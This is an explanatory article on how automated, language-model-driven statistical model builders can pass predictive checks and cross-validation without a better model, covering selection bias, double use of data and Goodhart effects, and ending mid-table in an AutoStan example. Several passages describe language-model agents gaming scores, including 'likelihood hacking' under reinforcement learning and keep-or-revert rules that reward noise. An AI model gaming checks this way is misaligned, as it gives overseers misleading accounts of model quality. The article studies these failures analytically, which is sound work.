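# How automated model builders can pass statistical checks without fixing the model

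## How automated model builders work, and what their checks measure

An automated model builder is a program, usually a language-model agent, that writes, fits and revises statistical models without a person deciding each step. Given a dataset and a short description of it, the builder produces a model written as code. To judge whether a fitted model is acceptable, it computes diagnostics, also called checks, such as how well the model predicts data left out of the fit or whether the fitting algorithm ran without warnings. It then changes the model until the results look good.

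A model can do well on a diagnostic and still be misspecified, meaning that its assumptions do not match the process that produced the data. Statisticians knew this long before language models existed, but software now revises statistical models, often using little information beyond the diagnostics.

### A small model, written as a program

Suppose a clinic counts its emergency admissions on ten days and gets 0, 1, 7, 2, 0, 9, 1, 3, 0 and 7. A first model treats each count as a draw from a Poisson distribution, the standard choice for events that happen independently at a constant rate. The model has one unknown, the rate θ, and gives a count y the probability θ^y · e^(−θ) / y!. Multiplying these probabilities over the ten days gives the likelihood, which is the probability of the whole dataset as a function of θ.

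The analyst also states which rates were plausible before the data came in. That distribution is the prior. Bayes' rule multiplies the two to give the posterior, which holds what the analyst should believe about θ afterwards:

p(θ | y) ∝ p(θ) · p(y₁ | θ) · … · p(y₁₀ | θ)

With a gamma distribution of mean 3 as the prior, the posterior here has mean 3.0 and standard deviation 0.52. A probabilistic program is code that states such a model, with its unknowns and its data, so that a general algorithm can fit it. In the language Stan, the core of this one takes two lines:

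```
rate ~ gamma(3, 1);
y ~ poisson(rate);
```

For most models, the posterior has no formula, so the software uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, an algorithm that moves through the possible parameter values and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The software usually runs several chains from different starting points and keeps a few thousand draws.

The clinic's model is clearly wrong. A Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean, but these counts have a mean of 3 and a variance of 11.6, perhaps because admissions come in outbreaks. The program still compiles and fits without errors or warnings.

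### Box's loop and its automation

Box's loop, named after the statistician George Box, is the cycle of building a model, fitting it, criticising the fit and revising the model. Noticing the excess variance and responding to it is one turn of the loop. At the clinic, the next model might use a negative binomial distribution, which has an extra parameter for the spread. In *Bayesian workflow*, Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues (2020) describe applied statistics as a long and untidy version of this loop, in which hopelessly wrong models are unavoidable steps towards useful ones. They do not advocate picking the best-fitting model from the series. The analyst is supposed to understand and justify each change.

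Earlier attempts to automate the loop needed an expert to define the space of models in advance. The Automatic Statistician of the 2010s, for example, searched over combinations of a few hand-chosen building blocks for curves and time series. Li, Fox and Goodman (2024), in *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models*, dropped that requirement by letting a language model write the programs. Their system, BoxLM, works in rounds:

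1. A proposal model (GPT-4 with vision) reads the data, a description of the columns, the best programs from the previous round and some written advice. It writes several new programs in PyMC, a Python library for probabilistic programs.
2. PyMC fits each program, and the system scores it, usually by cross-validation.
3. The top-scoring programs become the examples for the next round.
4. A critic model reads the top programs, their scores, the dataset, and the means and variances of data simulated from the fitted models. It writes the advice for the next round.

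The main experiment used three rounds of eight proposals on four small datasets, including the lengths of 27 dugongs and forty years of peregrine counts. Li, Fox and Goodman also made versions of the datasets with simulated observations and versions without descriptive labels, which gave twelve comparisons with programs written by human experts. BoxLM matched the experts in nine, under a lenient standard that counted any gap of up to four standard errors as a match.

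On the peregrine data, the loop failed to fix an obvious misfit. The labels were meant to help BoxLM use prior knowledge, but they led it to a logistic growth model, which suits animal populations in general but cannot reproduce the decline at the start of this series. Three rounds of criticism did not correct this, and the model scored −173 against the expert's −142 (higher is better). On the simulated version, removing the labels led BoxLM to a plain polynomial and raised its score from −179 to −136, close to the expert's −130.

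BoxLM did two things that recur in later work. It used the same cross-validation score to select programs and to compare its results with the experts'. It also set some priors by looking at the data. In the dugong program, a code comment describes the limit on adult length as "bounded by observed data". Cross-validation does not correct for this, because the prior stays the same whichever animal is left out. The limit was loose, so the harm was probably small.

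BoxLM's critic received only means and variances. In *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024), a language model writes its own summary statistics as Python functions. Ordinary code then tests whether the statistical model and the data differ on each one, correcting for the number of tests. The study compared this with a critic that read the model's predictions and critiqued them without running tests. In a constructed dataset on household radon, the true model used uranium level and floor, the starting model lacked floor, and two decoy columns had no effect. The critic without tests often prompted revisions that added every column, including the decoys. Five of CriticAL's twenty critiques passed the significance test, and four of those correctly pointed to floor.

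Later builders use the same loop with different components. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) gives its critic agent the CriticAL procedure as written instructions. *AutoStan* (Dürr, 2026) has no critic. A general coding agent edits a Stan file, sees a prediction score and the sampler's warnings, and keeps or reverts each change. By August 2026, the 2024 design had become the baseline in *Model Discovery Agent* (2026).

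### What each check measures

A posterior predictive check compares the observed data with data simulated from the fitted model, using a test statistic, a number that summarises one feature of a dataset. For the clinic, the software draws a rate from the posterior, simulates ten days, computes the statistic, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets whose statistic is at least as large as the observed one, and a value near 0 or 1 signals misfit. The observed variance-to-mean ratio is 3.9, while the simulated ratios cluster around 1, so p is practically zero for that statistic. If the statistic is the mean, p is about one half, because the fitted rate already matches the observed mean.

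So the check detects only misfit that shows up in its statistic. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026) proves detection under this condition, assuming that the observed statistic already lies in the tail of the model's predictions. Gelman and colleagues also point out that the check uses the same data for fitting and testing, so a model that overfits closely enough to reproduce the observed values will pass.

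Prediction scores avoid that by testing on other data. The log score is the average log probability that a model gives to data outside the fit; some papers report its negative, NLPD, where lower is better. Leave-one-out cross-validation estimates it without new data, by predicting each observation from all the others. The total of the log probabilities is the ELPD, short for expected log predictive density:

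ELPD = log p(y₁ | all but y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | all but yₙ)

The Poisson model gives the count of nine on the clinic's busiest day a probability of 0.0038 when that day is part of the fit, and 0.0012 when it is left out. Refitting for every observation is slow, so Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, showed how to reweight the draws from a single fit instead. This shortcut can fail for influential observations, and it includes a number that warns of such cases. In *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, Vehtari and Bockting (2026) tested the methods on 37 combinations of model and dataset. They found that full refitting sometimes gives a wrong total too, but that their proposed error estimate flags those cases.

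The log score has strong support because, averaged over unlimited new data, the true distribution scores highest, and any other distribution scores lower by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. But a real dataset gives only an estimate of that average, and reporting the best estimate among many models adds selection-induced bias, an overestimate caused by selecting the highest score. This reasoning also requires the program to define a proper probability distribution over the data. Likelihood hacking raises the reported likelihood by breaking that requirement.

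The way data are left out determines which predictions cross-validation tests. If a dataset has twenty measurements per patient, leaving out one measurement tests predictions for patients whose other measurements were used to fit the model. Predictions for new patients are harder, and testing them requires leaving out all of a patient's data at once. ELPD also has no absolute scale. It only ranks models against each other, so the highest-ranked model may still be bad.

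R-hat belongs to the convergence diagnostics, the warning signals about the sampling algorithm. It compares the spread of all chains pooled together with the spread inside each chain:

R-hat = √(pooled variance / average within-chain variance)

If the chains have all explored the same distribution, R-hat is close to 1. In *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) recommend using the draws only when R-hat is below 1.01 and the effective sample size exceeds 400. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would carry the same information. They also built cases where the traditional R-hat misses a problem that their rank-based version detects. In one, a single chain out of four had only a third of the variance of the others, and the traditional R-hat stayed well under the long-used threshold of 1.1 in all 1,000 repetitions.

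Divergences are warnings from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the default sampler in Stan and PyMC. The sampler simulates a path through parameter space in small steps, and a divergence marks a place where the steps were too coarse for the shape of the posterior. Divergences often come from models with groups. As the estimated variation between groups approaches zero, the posterior narrows into a funnel that no single step size suits, and the sampler may miss part of the distribution.

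R-hat and divergences indicate how well the algorithm explored the posterior of the model it was given, not whether that model is right. The clinic's Poisson model would easily pass both checks. Sampling problems often come from a badly chosen model, so a warning is worth following up, but the absence of warnings is much weaker evidence that the model is a good one.

Simulation-based calibration tests the fitting procedure on data with known answers. The analyst draws parameter values from the prior, simulates a dataset from them, fits the model, and compares the posterior with the values that generated the data. Averaged over many repetitions, the posteriors should match the prior. The basic version doesn't use the real data, so it cannot show whether the model fits them. As Gelman and colleagues note, it can also miss a faulty program if the posterior is always the same as the prior.

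### Goodhart's law

The analyst cannot compute whether the model is right enough for its purpose, so each of these checks serves as a proxy. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing on British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Here, a Goodhart effect occurs when optimising a measure weakens its link to the thing it stood for. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, each of which has a counterpart in model building.

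- In the regressional variant the measure equals the goal plus noise, and selecting for a high measure also selects for lucky noise. The program with the best cross-validation score out of 24 is partly the one whose score erred most in its favour.
- In the extremal variant the link holds for ordinary cases and fails at the extremes. Simulated data that resemble the real data usually indicate a good model, but a program with one free parameter per observation can copy every count and predict nothing.
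- In the causal variant an action changes the measure without passing through the goal. A builder deletes the group-level variation that caused the divergences; the warnings stop, and the groups still differ.
- In the adversarial variant a second agent, with goals of its own, works on the measure. A language model rewarded for a reported likelihood learns to write programs that report an inflated one.

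The regressional effect is unavoidable with any imperfect measure, but it is the easiest to correct for. If the candidates' true quality and the noise in their scores are both normally distributed with equal variance, half of a winner's lead over the average is noise, so the analyst can halve the lead. The extremal variant has no such formula. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it harder to anticipate, because the behaviour changes sharply as the optimisation gets stronger.

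The harm from selecting candidates by an imperfect score depends on how the score's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes a simple model in which the measure equals the goal plus a random discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, the effect is weak. If it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation between measure and goal turns negative among the top scores, so the highest-scoring candidates tend to be worse than those slightly below them. This result is a derivation, not an observation of any model builder, but it suggests that the most worrying scores are those whose errors have no upper limit, including a likelihood that the program computes for itself.

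### Three strengths of optimisation

Manheim and Garrabrant stress that Goodhart effects matter more as more optimisation power goes into the measure. Builders apply it at three strengths.

The mildest form is picking the best of several finished models. The models don't change in response to the score, but picking the highest scorer favours models whose scores overstate their quality. The same would happen if a generator wrote programs at random, so the effect doesn't depend on intent.

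Revising on feedback is stronger, because each new model responds to the last check's results. BoxLM combines this with picking the best, through its retained examples and its critic's advice. Here too nobody needs to cheat, as an example involving people shows. Gelman and colleagues recount that their 2020 US election forecast at one point gave Joe Biden a 99% chance of winning the national vote. That looked too high, so they went back to the code, found real bugs, made other improvements and arrived at 98%. Every correction was honest, but they might never have looked for the bugs if the first number had seemed reasonable, so the final model depended on which results had struck them as odd. Similarly, an agent that investigates only failed checks will fix only the errors that make a check fail.

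The strongest form is reinforcement learning on the score. The first two forms leave the language model fixed, but this one adjusts its weights so that high-scoring programs become more likely. Whatever raised the score, sound or not, then carries over to the next dataset. Li, Fox and Goodman did not train their model in 2024 but named fine-tuning as a possible next step. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied language models optimised against a learned score. It left out adversarial manipulation of the score, saying its models were not powerful enough for that, and warned that its results might break down for models that were.

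## Passing posterior predictive checks without a better model

A model that describes the process poorly can still pass a posterior predictive check if fitting has already matched it to the feature being tested, or if its predictions are so vague that almost any data would look typical.

### Using the data twice

For observed data y, simulated data y_rep and test statistic T, the p-value of the check is

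p = Pr( T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | y )

An automated builder also needs a cut-off. In *Calibration, Not Compilation*, a model fails if the smaller of p and 1 − p is below 0.01 for any statistic.

This formula uses the observed data y twice, to determine the posterior that generates y_rep and to set the value that T(y_rep) has to reach. We can easily solve the case of n observations from a normal distribution by hand, with unknown mean μ, known standard deviation σ, a flat prior on μ, and the sample mean ȳ as the test statistic.

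1. The posterior of μ is normal, centred on ȳ, with variance σ²/n.
2. For a given μ, the mean of a simulated dataset is normal, centred on μ, with variance σ²/n.
3. Averaged over the posterior, the simulated mean is therefore normal, centred on ȳ, with variance 2σ²/n.
4. A normal distribution centred on ȳ exceeds ȳ half the time, so p = 0.5.

No step depends on the actual readings, so the check on the mean would still return exactly one half even if they came from a broken instrument.

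In the same model, the sample variance behaves differently because its distribution depends on σ, which is fixed, and not on μ. Fitting μ therefore doesn't help the model match the variance, and the p-value works like that of an ordinary test. Most statistics fall between these two cases. Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, note that the p-values generally concentrate near one half even when the model is true. A p-value of 0.3 can therefore be unremarkable for one statistic and surprising for another.

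More parameters make the problem worse. Suppose each observation gets its own mean, so that yᵢ is normal with mean μᵢ and a small fixed standard deviation s, and every μᵢ has a flat prior. The posterior of μᵢ is centred on yᵢ, and a simulated observation is normal around yᵢ with standard deviation √2 · s. If yᵢ is 4.2 and s is 0.01, most simulated values lie between 4.17 and 4.23. Every simulated dataset is therefore a copy of the real one with a little noise added, and almost any statistic that varies smoothly with the data lands just above its observed value about as often as just below it. The model passes checks on the mean, the skewness and the autocorrelation, and would pass checks on new statistics of this kind too. But the next observation has its own mean, about which the existing data contain no information, so with a flat prior the model makes no prediction for it.

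Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, constructed a less extreme case, a regression with 50 observations and 100 coefficients. The prior variance of the coefficients controls how closely this model can follow the data. When the variance was large, the model overfitted and its coefficients were far from the true ones, yet a predictive check on the standardised residuals did not reject it. A check using the same statistic on held-out data did reject it.

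### Matching the statistic that failed

A revision loop can bring a model closer to this state one parameter at a time. If the normal model fixes σ at 1 while the data have a standard deviation of 3, the variance check fails and the critic reports it. The obvious response is to estimate σ from the data. With the usual vague prior, the simulated variance divided by the observed variance then follows an F distribution with n − 1 and n − 1 degrees of freedom. Its median is 1 whatever the data are, so p is always exactly 0.5 and the revised model cannot fail the variance check.

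This was a sensible revision, since a model with an estimated spread usually predicts better than one with the wrong spread. But the new p-value isn't evidence for the revision. If most of the data sat near zero with a few values around 10, a bell curve would describe the data poorly but still pass the variance check.

In *Calibration, Not Compilation*, the language model receives feedback on which statistic is misfit, for instance that the data's spread is in the extreme tail of the predictions, and has to find the fix itself. The automated verdict is based on four statistics: the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum and the number of zeros.

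An invented example shows what such a list can miss. A second clinic counts emergency admissions over thirty days that include three outbreaks. Each outbreak has the same ten daily counts: 0, 0, 1, 3, 7, 9, 7, 2, 1, 0. The builder starts with a Poisson model and sees only the first four rows of this table. The p-values are approximate. The last row is the lag-1 autocorrelation, which measures how strongly each day's count resembles the next day's.

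| Statistic | Observed | p, Poisson model | p, negative binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 3.3 | below 0.001 | 0.6 |
| Maximum | 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Number of zeros | 9 | below 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation (not examined) | 0.70 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

The Poisson model fails the checks on spread and number of zeros. The builder switches to a negative binomial, which matches the spread and also happens to produce about the right number of zeros. All four checks pass and the loop stops.

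The revised model improves on the first but still treats the days as independent. After a day with seven or more admissions, the next day's count averages 6, and after a day with none it averages 0.4. The model forecasts an average of 3 in both cases, which makes it useless for deciding how many staff to call in tomorrow. More rounds of revision would not help, because none of the four statistics depends on the order of the days.

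The benchmark in *Calibration, Not Compilation* contains three planted errors of this type, in which a program ignores structure over time. The paper's catalogue lists an autocorrelation statistic as the diagnostic that flags all three, but the formula for the automated verdict doesn't include one. Another error, a regression with the wrong link function (the formula that turns predictors into a probability or a rate), largely escaped detection. That model reproduced the features the checks were tracking.

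Repeated revision also weakens these checks for a more general reason, given by Cademartori (2023) in *Joint p-Values for Higher-Powered Bayesian Model Checking with Frequentist Guarantees*. Each setting of the model's parameters, θ, has its own p-value, and a posterior predictive p-value is the average of these over the posterior. The more the individual p-values vary, the more tightly the averages cluster around one half across possible datasets. Revision usually adds parameters, and a larger model usually leaves a wider variety of data-generating processes plausible, so the individual p-values vary more. This tendency is not guaranteed, because one term in the derivation can have either sign. Where it holds, a workflow that keeps expanding the model in response to checks will drift towards models that the same checks can hardly reject.

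### Widening the predictions

Averaging can hide a misfit even when the model has not matched anything. Cademartori (2023), in *Identifiability and Falsifiability*, gives an example with two observations, −10 and 10. The model assumes both come from the same Student-t distribution (a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal) with scale 1 and an unknown centre. The observations are twenty scale units apart, so no centre fits both, and the posterior splits evenly between values near −10 and values near 10.

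When the second observation is the test statistic, simulations from the upper half of the posterior often reach 10 and those from the lower half almost never do, which averages to a p-value of about 0.165. By symmetry, the first observation has the same p-value. Both checks pass, although the model could hardly ever generate this pair. Cademartori's remedy is a joint p-value, the fraction of simulated datasets that are extreme on both statistics at once. In this example it would be practically zero.

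A builder can get the same result by adding a source of variation whose size the data cannot determine. Suppose a theory predicts a mean of 0, and an experiment finds a mean of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1. The theory is off by five standard errors, and the p-value is below one in a million. The builder then adds a session effect, an unknown shift shared by every observation in the experiment, and gives it a standard deviation of 0.5. The predicted mean now has a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.5²) = 0.51, and the p-value rises to 0.16.

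That figure assumes the code draws a fresh session effect for each simulated dataset. If the code reuses the effect estimated from the real session, p is about 0.45, this time because of the double use of data. The builder also makes this choice, since it writes the simulation code, and the check passes either way. Session effects exist, but data from a single session cannot distinguish a session effect from a wrong theory.

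Cruder ways of widening predictions are easier to catch. If the builder increased the noise on every observation, the simulated datasets would be more spread out than the real one, and the model would fail a two-sided check on the standard deviation. A shared shift can pass this check because it moves whole datasets without changing the spread inside them. *Calibration, Not Compilation* reports a related problem in its benchmark, where programs that ignored differences between groups sometimes made predictions wide enough to hide the variation they had left out. The researchers had planted those errors, so this was not a builder widening its predictions to pass a check.

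### The dispute over calibration

Statisticians have argued since the 1990s about whether the clustering near one half is a defect. Bayarri and Berger (2000) and Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura (2000) consider it one. They want a p-value that is uniformly distributed when the model is correct, so that a threshold of 0.05 rejects a correct model 5% of the time. A p-value that clusters near one half rejects correct models less often, but it also misses wrong ones. *Bayesian Checking of the Second Levels of Hierarchical Models* (2008) warns of a "severe conservatism incapable of detecting clearly inappropriate models".

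Bayarri and Berger's solution is to fit the model only to the information in the data that the test statistic does not contain:

p(θ | y without T) ∝ p(θ) · p(y | θ, T(y))

Simulations from this partial posterior then give the p-value. In the normal example, the sample mean contains all the information in the data about μ, so removing it leaves only the prior. A published *Comment* (2008) on the method points out that this happens with every sufficient statistic. If the prior is flat, there is nothing left to test. The *Comment* also says the calculation is likely to be troublesome in practice.

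Hjort (2005), in *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values*, keeps the original p-value and recalibrates it. The analyst simulates many datasets from the prior and the model, computes the posterior predictive p-value for each, and sees where the p-value from the real data falls among them. This usually means refitting the model to every simulated dataset. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022) calls such calibration computationally prohibitive in general, and says other proposals do not seem to have caught on because they need a new derivation for each model.

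Recalibration may not be enough even where it is practical. It accounts for how strongly fitting usually pulls the predictions towards the observed data, but it does not undo that pull. Moran and colleagues describe a setting where the recalibrated checks fail to reject a wrong model even with unlimited data.

Andrew Gelman, who helped to develop posterior predictive checks, argues that their p-values need no calibration. In an email exchange with the epidemiologist Sander Greenland, published as *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*, Gelman says that the p-value is just the probability, under the fitted model, that new data would be more extreme than the observed data. He already knows that nearly every model he works with is false, so he has no use for a test designed to reject false models as often as possible. He wants to see how the data depart from the model,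 preferably in a graph. On this view, p = 0.5 for the normal mean is the correct result, because a model with a free mean does reproduce the mean of its own data.

Greenland compares the practice to testing a classifier on the data used to build it, which grossly overstates its accuracy. The two disagree most clearly over one of Gelman's examples. A measurement with a standard error of 1 comes out at 500, five prior standard deviations from a prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 100. The posterior moves almost all the way to 500, and the posterior predictive p-value is 0.49. Gelman considers the fitted model fine for predicting further measurements of the same quantity, since the data have overwhelmed the prior. Greenland first suspects that someone may have misrecorded the number or made it up, and he wants a check that would flag it. He proposes reporting a recalibrated or prior-based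 check alongside the usual one. Gelman agrees that it is good to look at several kinds of replication but will not make it a rule, and the exchange ends without agreement.

### When software reads the result

Gelman defends posterior predictive checks as used by a person, who sees a discrepancy, thinks about what might have caused it, and doesn't have to treat a pass as approval. An automated builder that stops once every p-value exceeds 0.01 is using the checks to accept models, a use Gelman does not claim for them.

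The defence does hold for small p-values. Cademartori cites Meng's 1994 proof that, if the model and its prior are correct, a p-value below α occurs with probability at most 2α. A p-value of 0.001 on a single statistic chosen in advance is therefore good evidence of misfit, even without calibration, and is useful for a critic to report to the builder.

The defence fails for large p-values. Gelman stresses that the choice of statistic should depend on what the model is for, and that a check on skewness may miss a problem with kurtosis (the weight of the tails). An analyst who knew the clinic wanted next-day forecasts would look at the order of the days, but a builder with a fixed list of statistics won't, and it has adapted the model to that list. After revision, the model is often least likely to fail the checks that prompted the changes, so passing them shows little more than that the builder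 followed the feedback.

Cademartori makes a similar point about human analysts. Even someone who only wants to explore misfit must eventually stop revising, and whether the model is acceptable then depends partly on how hard its tests were to pass. Graphical checks have the same problem, because if fitting has pulled the simulations towards the data, they will also look too much like the data in a plot.

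Greenland's worry about the misrecorded 500 is also more serious with an automated builder. A person might well notice that the value is far from anything expected, but a builder that relies on the posterior check gets a p-value of 0.49, so nothing prompts it to look further.

A calibrated p-value would not solve the problem either, because its guarantee only covers a model chosen without reference to the test result. If a builder tries twenty revisions and keeps one that passes, the p-value of that revision is no longer uniformly distributed. This follows from the definition of calibration, however the p-value is computed. One solution is to compute the statistic on data that neither the fit nor the builder has used, as holdout predictive checks do.

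### Letting a language model choose the statistics

A longer and less predictable list of statistics makes the checks harder to satisfy by accident. CriticAL, the 2024 system in which a language model writes the test statistics, was an early attempt to produce such a list automatically. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo the program and a description of the dataset, but not the data or the model's predictions. Withholding these kept the choice of statistics independent of the observed values, which helps keep the p-values valid, but it also caused some oversights. For a dataset on mesquite bushes, the critic gave poor advice about transforming the data, even though the model could predict negative values for a quantity that is never negative.

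Li and colleagues tested CriticAL on data from three known distributions, paired with simulations from either the right model or a wrong one, such as a normal model for heavy-tailed data. They repeated this on twenty fresh datasets per pair, with 24 proposed statistics each time. At every false alarm rate, CriticAL detected more of the wrong models than a standard check on the mean and variance. For the heavy-tailed data it proposed kurtosis, the right feature to examine. On real datasets it often compared subgroups, for example by subtracting the standard deviation of radon levels on the first floor from that in basements. Some of these comparisons revealed misfits that the same statistic missed when computed on the whole dataset.

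The critiques also helped a second language model improve programs that experts had written for real datasets. The revision beat the original's score by more than two standard errors in 82% of cases. Revisions guided by CriticAL beat those guided by a critic that saw only the program 53% of the time and lost to them 29% of the time. Both comparisons used the best-scoring revision out of many, so selection accounts for some of the improvement.

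Testing many statistics makes the opposite error more likely, a false alarm about a correct model. With 24 independent tests at the 0.05 level, a correct model would fail at least one 71% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁴). CriticAL therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, so a statistic counts as significant only if its raw p-value is below about 0.002. In the constructed test, the false alarm rate stayed close to the chosen threshold.

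Auto-Psych, the system in *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*, adapts this critic but appears to leave out the correction. The critic writes eight statistics per round, and every one with a p-value of 0.05 or less goes to the agent that proposes new models. The published pseudocode doesn't adjust for testing eight at once. If the tests were independent and calibrated, a correct model would trigger at least one false alarm in 34% of rounds, and there can be five rounds after each experiment. Using the same data to fit and check the model pushes p-values towards one half, which lowers that figure by an unknown amount.

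Each false alarm can lead the proposing agent to add a mechanism that explains nothing, and the models that Auto-Psych produced contain some of these mechanisms. Its best model of how people judge the randomness of coin flips has 17 parameters for the group and six more for each participant, while the most complex starting model had seven in total. In a second task, people guessed which picture a one-word clue referred to. When the researchers removed mechanisms from the winning model for this task one at a time, the first five removals barely changed its predictions. One of the five removed mechanisms adjusted for whether a picture was in colour or monochrome, although none of the pictures was monochrome.

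This happened in a running system, but the study does not trace the idle mechanisms to false alarms, and the proposing agents could have added them for other reasons. Removing more soon made the predictions worse, so much of the added complexity was useful. The researchers also tested the picture-guessing models on 1,108 new participants in an experiment with a preregistered analysis. The best models from two of the three runs significantly outperformed the best starting model, but the third run's best model did not.

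Auto-Psych uses predictive checks only to suggest changes to a model, which is close to the use Gelman defends. It chooses which models to keep by their cross-validation score.

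## Choosing the best cross-validation or held-out score among many models

When a builder chooses the model with the best prediction score, as BoxLM and Auto-Psych do, that score is too good on average, even if each model's score is unbiased on its own. This is called selection-induced bias, or the optimizer's curse in decision analysis. Its size depends on how many models the builder compares and how noisy their scores are.

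### The size of the bias

Suppose a builder writes K models that predict equally well, and their scores have independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation s.

1. The score of model k is m + s · zₖ, where m is the quality that all the models share and zₖ is a draw from a standard normal distribution.
2. The winner is the model with the largest z.
3. All K draws fall below a value x with probability Φ(x)^K, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives the distribution of the largest draw.
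4. If E(K) is the mean of that distribution, the winner's score exceeds m by s · E(K) on average.

| Number of models, K | 2 | 3 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overestimate | 0.6s | 0.8s | 1.5s | 1.9s | 2.5s |

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives matching figures for three options and for thirty, and the overestimate for thirty is about 2s. Most of the overestimate comes from the first 10 models, and going from 10 to 100 adds only one more s.

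Real scores are rarely independent, because the builder tests all its models on the same data. If the clinic's held-out days include an unusual outbreak, every model's score drops, and the drop has no influence on which model wins. If the scores have correlation ρ, only the part of the noise that differs between models matters, and the bias becomes

s · √(1 − ρ) · E(K)

With 20 models and a correlation of 0.9 between their scores, the bias is 0.6s instead of 1.9s. This is because the bias depends on the noise in the differences between scores, which can be much smaller than the noise in the scores themselves. The bias also shrinks when the models differ in quality, because a model whose real lead is many times the noise would have won without a lucky score.

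### Estimating and correcting it

McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, distinguish an inflated score from a bad choice of model. The selected model's score can be far too optimistic even when that model predicts about as well as any other candidate.

In their first simulation, they generated 100 observations and compared a model without predictors with models that each used a single predictor, only one of which had any effect. The bias was negligible when they compared two models, but with 100, the winning score was unsafe to rely on until the real effect reached about 0.3 (with predictors and outcome having standard deviation 1). Yet the chosen model never predicted much worse than the best one available.

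Their method estimates the noise from the candidates' own scores:

1. Subtract a baseline model's ELPD from that of every candidate.
2. Estimate the noise from the upper half of these differences, by how far they spread above the median.
3. Multiply it by the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. McLatchie and Vehtari use a slightly cautious approximation, which gives 1.64 for ten models where the exact value is 1.54.
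4. If the best difference is smaller than this product, treat the candidates as equally good and average their predictions instead of picking one.

The calculation needs no extra model fits, whereas the main alternative, nested cross-validation, repeats the whole selection inside every fold. Stan's `loo_compare`, which ranks models by ELPD, runs a version of the check when it receives more than eleven models and prints a warning if the differences could be due to chance. A builder that only compares its newest model with the current best would never trigger that warning, because it compares two models at a time.

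The bias can accumulate over repeated selections. McLatchie and Vehtari studied forward search, which repeatedly adds whichever single predictor gives the best score. For gains small enough to be noise, they subtract 1.5 times the step 3 threshold. The factor exceeds 1 because a dataset that inflates a model's cross-validation score also tends to produce a fit that is worse than average on new data. They based the factor on a correlation of about −0.8 in a single published example and acknowledge that it is a rule of thumb.

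In simulations with 100 predictors, 15 of them useful, the bias was negligible once there were more than four observations per predictor. With one observation per predictor, the bias was substantial and the correction removed only part of it. On four real datasets, the corrected scores usually followed the test scores well enough to show where to stop adding predictors, although the correction was too large on one of them, a set of sonar readings. Priors that pull weak effects towards zero reduced the bias itself, because they made the candidates' predictions more alike.

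When there are only two models, McLatchie and Vehtari consider the choice safe if their ELPDs differ by more than 4. When the difference is smaller, its usual standard error tends to be too small. In *Uncertainty in Bayesian LOO-CV Model Comparison*, Vehtari (2025) advises caution when the models make very similar predictions, when there are fewer than about 100 observations, or when the models are misspecified. In one of his examples, the models predict the energy content of milk in 17 primate species. The best model's ELPD was 4.0 higher than the simplest model's, with a standard error of 2.4, which implies a 95% probability that it predicts better. Doubling the standard error, as he suggests for such a small dataset, lowers that probability to about 80%.

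Misspecification can also hide a real difference between models. In a study of sleep deprivation, a model that let the effect of lost sleep vary between people had a cross-validation score 12 higher than a simpler model's, with a standard error of 9.9. Two outliers caused much of that uncertainty. After Vehtari switched to a noise distribution that tolerates outliers, the difference was 45, with a standard error of 8.6.

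### AutoStan's keep-or-revert rule

Dürr's AutoStan, released in March 2026, selects a model step by step and reports the score of every model it tried. The agent is Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6. It receives 56 lines of general instructions and a short description of the dataset, with the variable names disguised if the data are synthetic. It reads the training data, writes a Stan program and runs an evaluation script, which fits the program and returns its NLPD on a fixed test set. File permissions prevent the agent from opening the test data or reading the script.

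The instructions tell the agent that "NLPD is the only metric". The run ends after three rounds in a row without improvement, or after twenty models in total, but the instructions set no minimum gain for keeping a change. In one run the agent kept a change that lowered the NLPD by 0.0001.

Every score depends on the test observations, even though the agent never sees them, and the agent sees the full number instead of just a pass or fail. The agent also builds each new version on the last one it kept, so lucky gains add up.

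Suppose no edit makes any real difference, and each changes the score by independent noise with standard deviation d. Half of the edits then look like improvements, by 0.8d on average, and the agent keeps them. Under AutoStan's stopping rule, a run would last about eleven edits, of which the agent would keep five or six, and the score would improve by about 4.4d. Picking the best of eleven independent variants of the starting model would gain only 1.6d. In practice the score would improve less than 4.4d, because edits overlap and a useless edit usually reduces accuracy on new data somewhat. But this rule produces a steadily improving score followed by three failures even from noise.

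### Two runs with a known answer

For the synthetic datasets, Dürr could compare the agent's models with the process that generated the data. One dataset had 20 groups, each with its own mean, and normal noise with the same spread everywhere. It had 800 observations for training and 200 for testing. The true process scored 1.4039 on the test set.

| Round | Change | NLPD | Decision | In the true process? |
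|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Group means, one shared spread | 1.4036 | start | yes |
| 1 | Same model in a different parameterisation | 1.4035 | keep | yes |
| 2 | Separate spread for each group | 1.4025 | keep | no |
| 3 | Student-t noise instead of normal | 1.4018 | keep | no |
| 4 | Tighter priors, set by looking at the data | 1.4014 | keep | does not apply |
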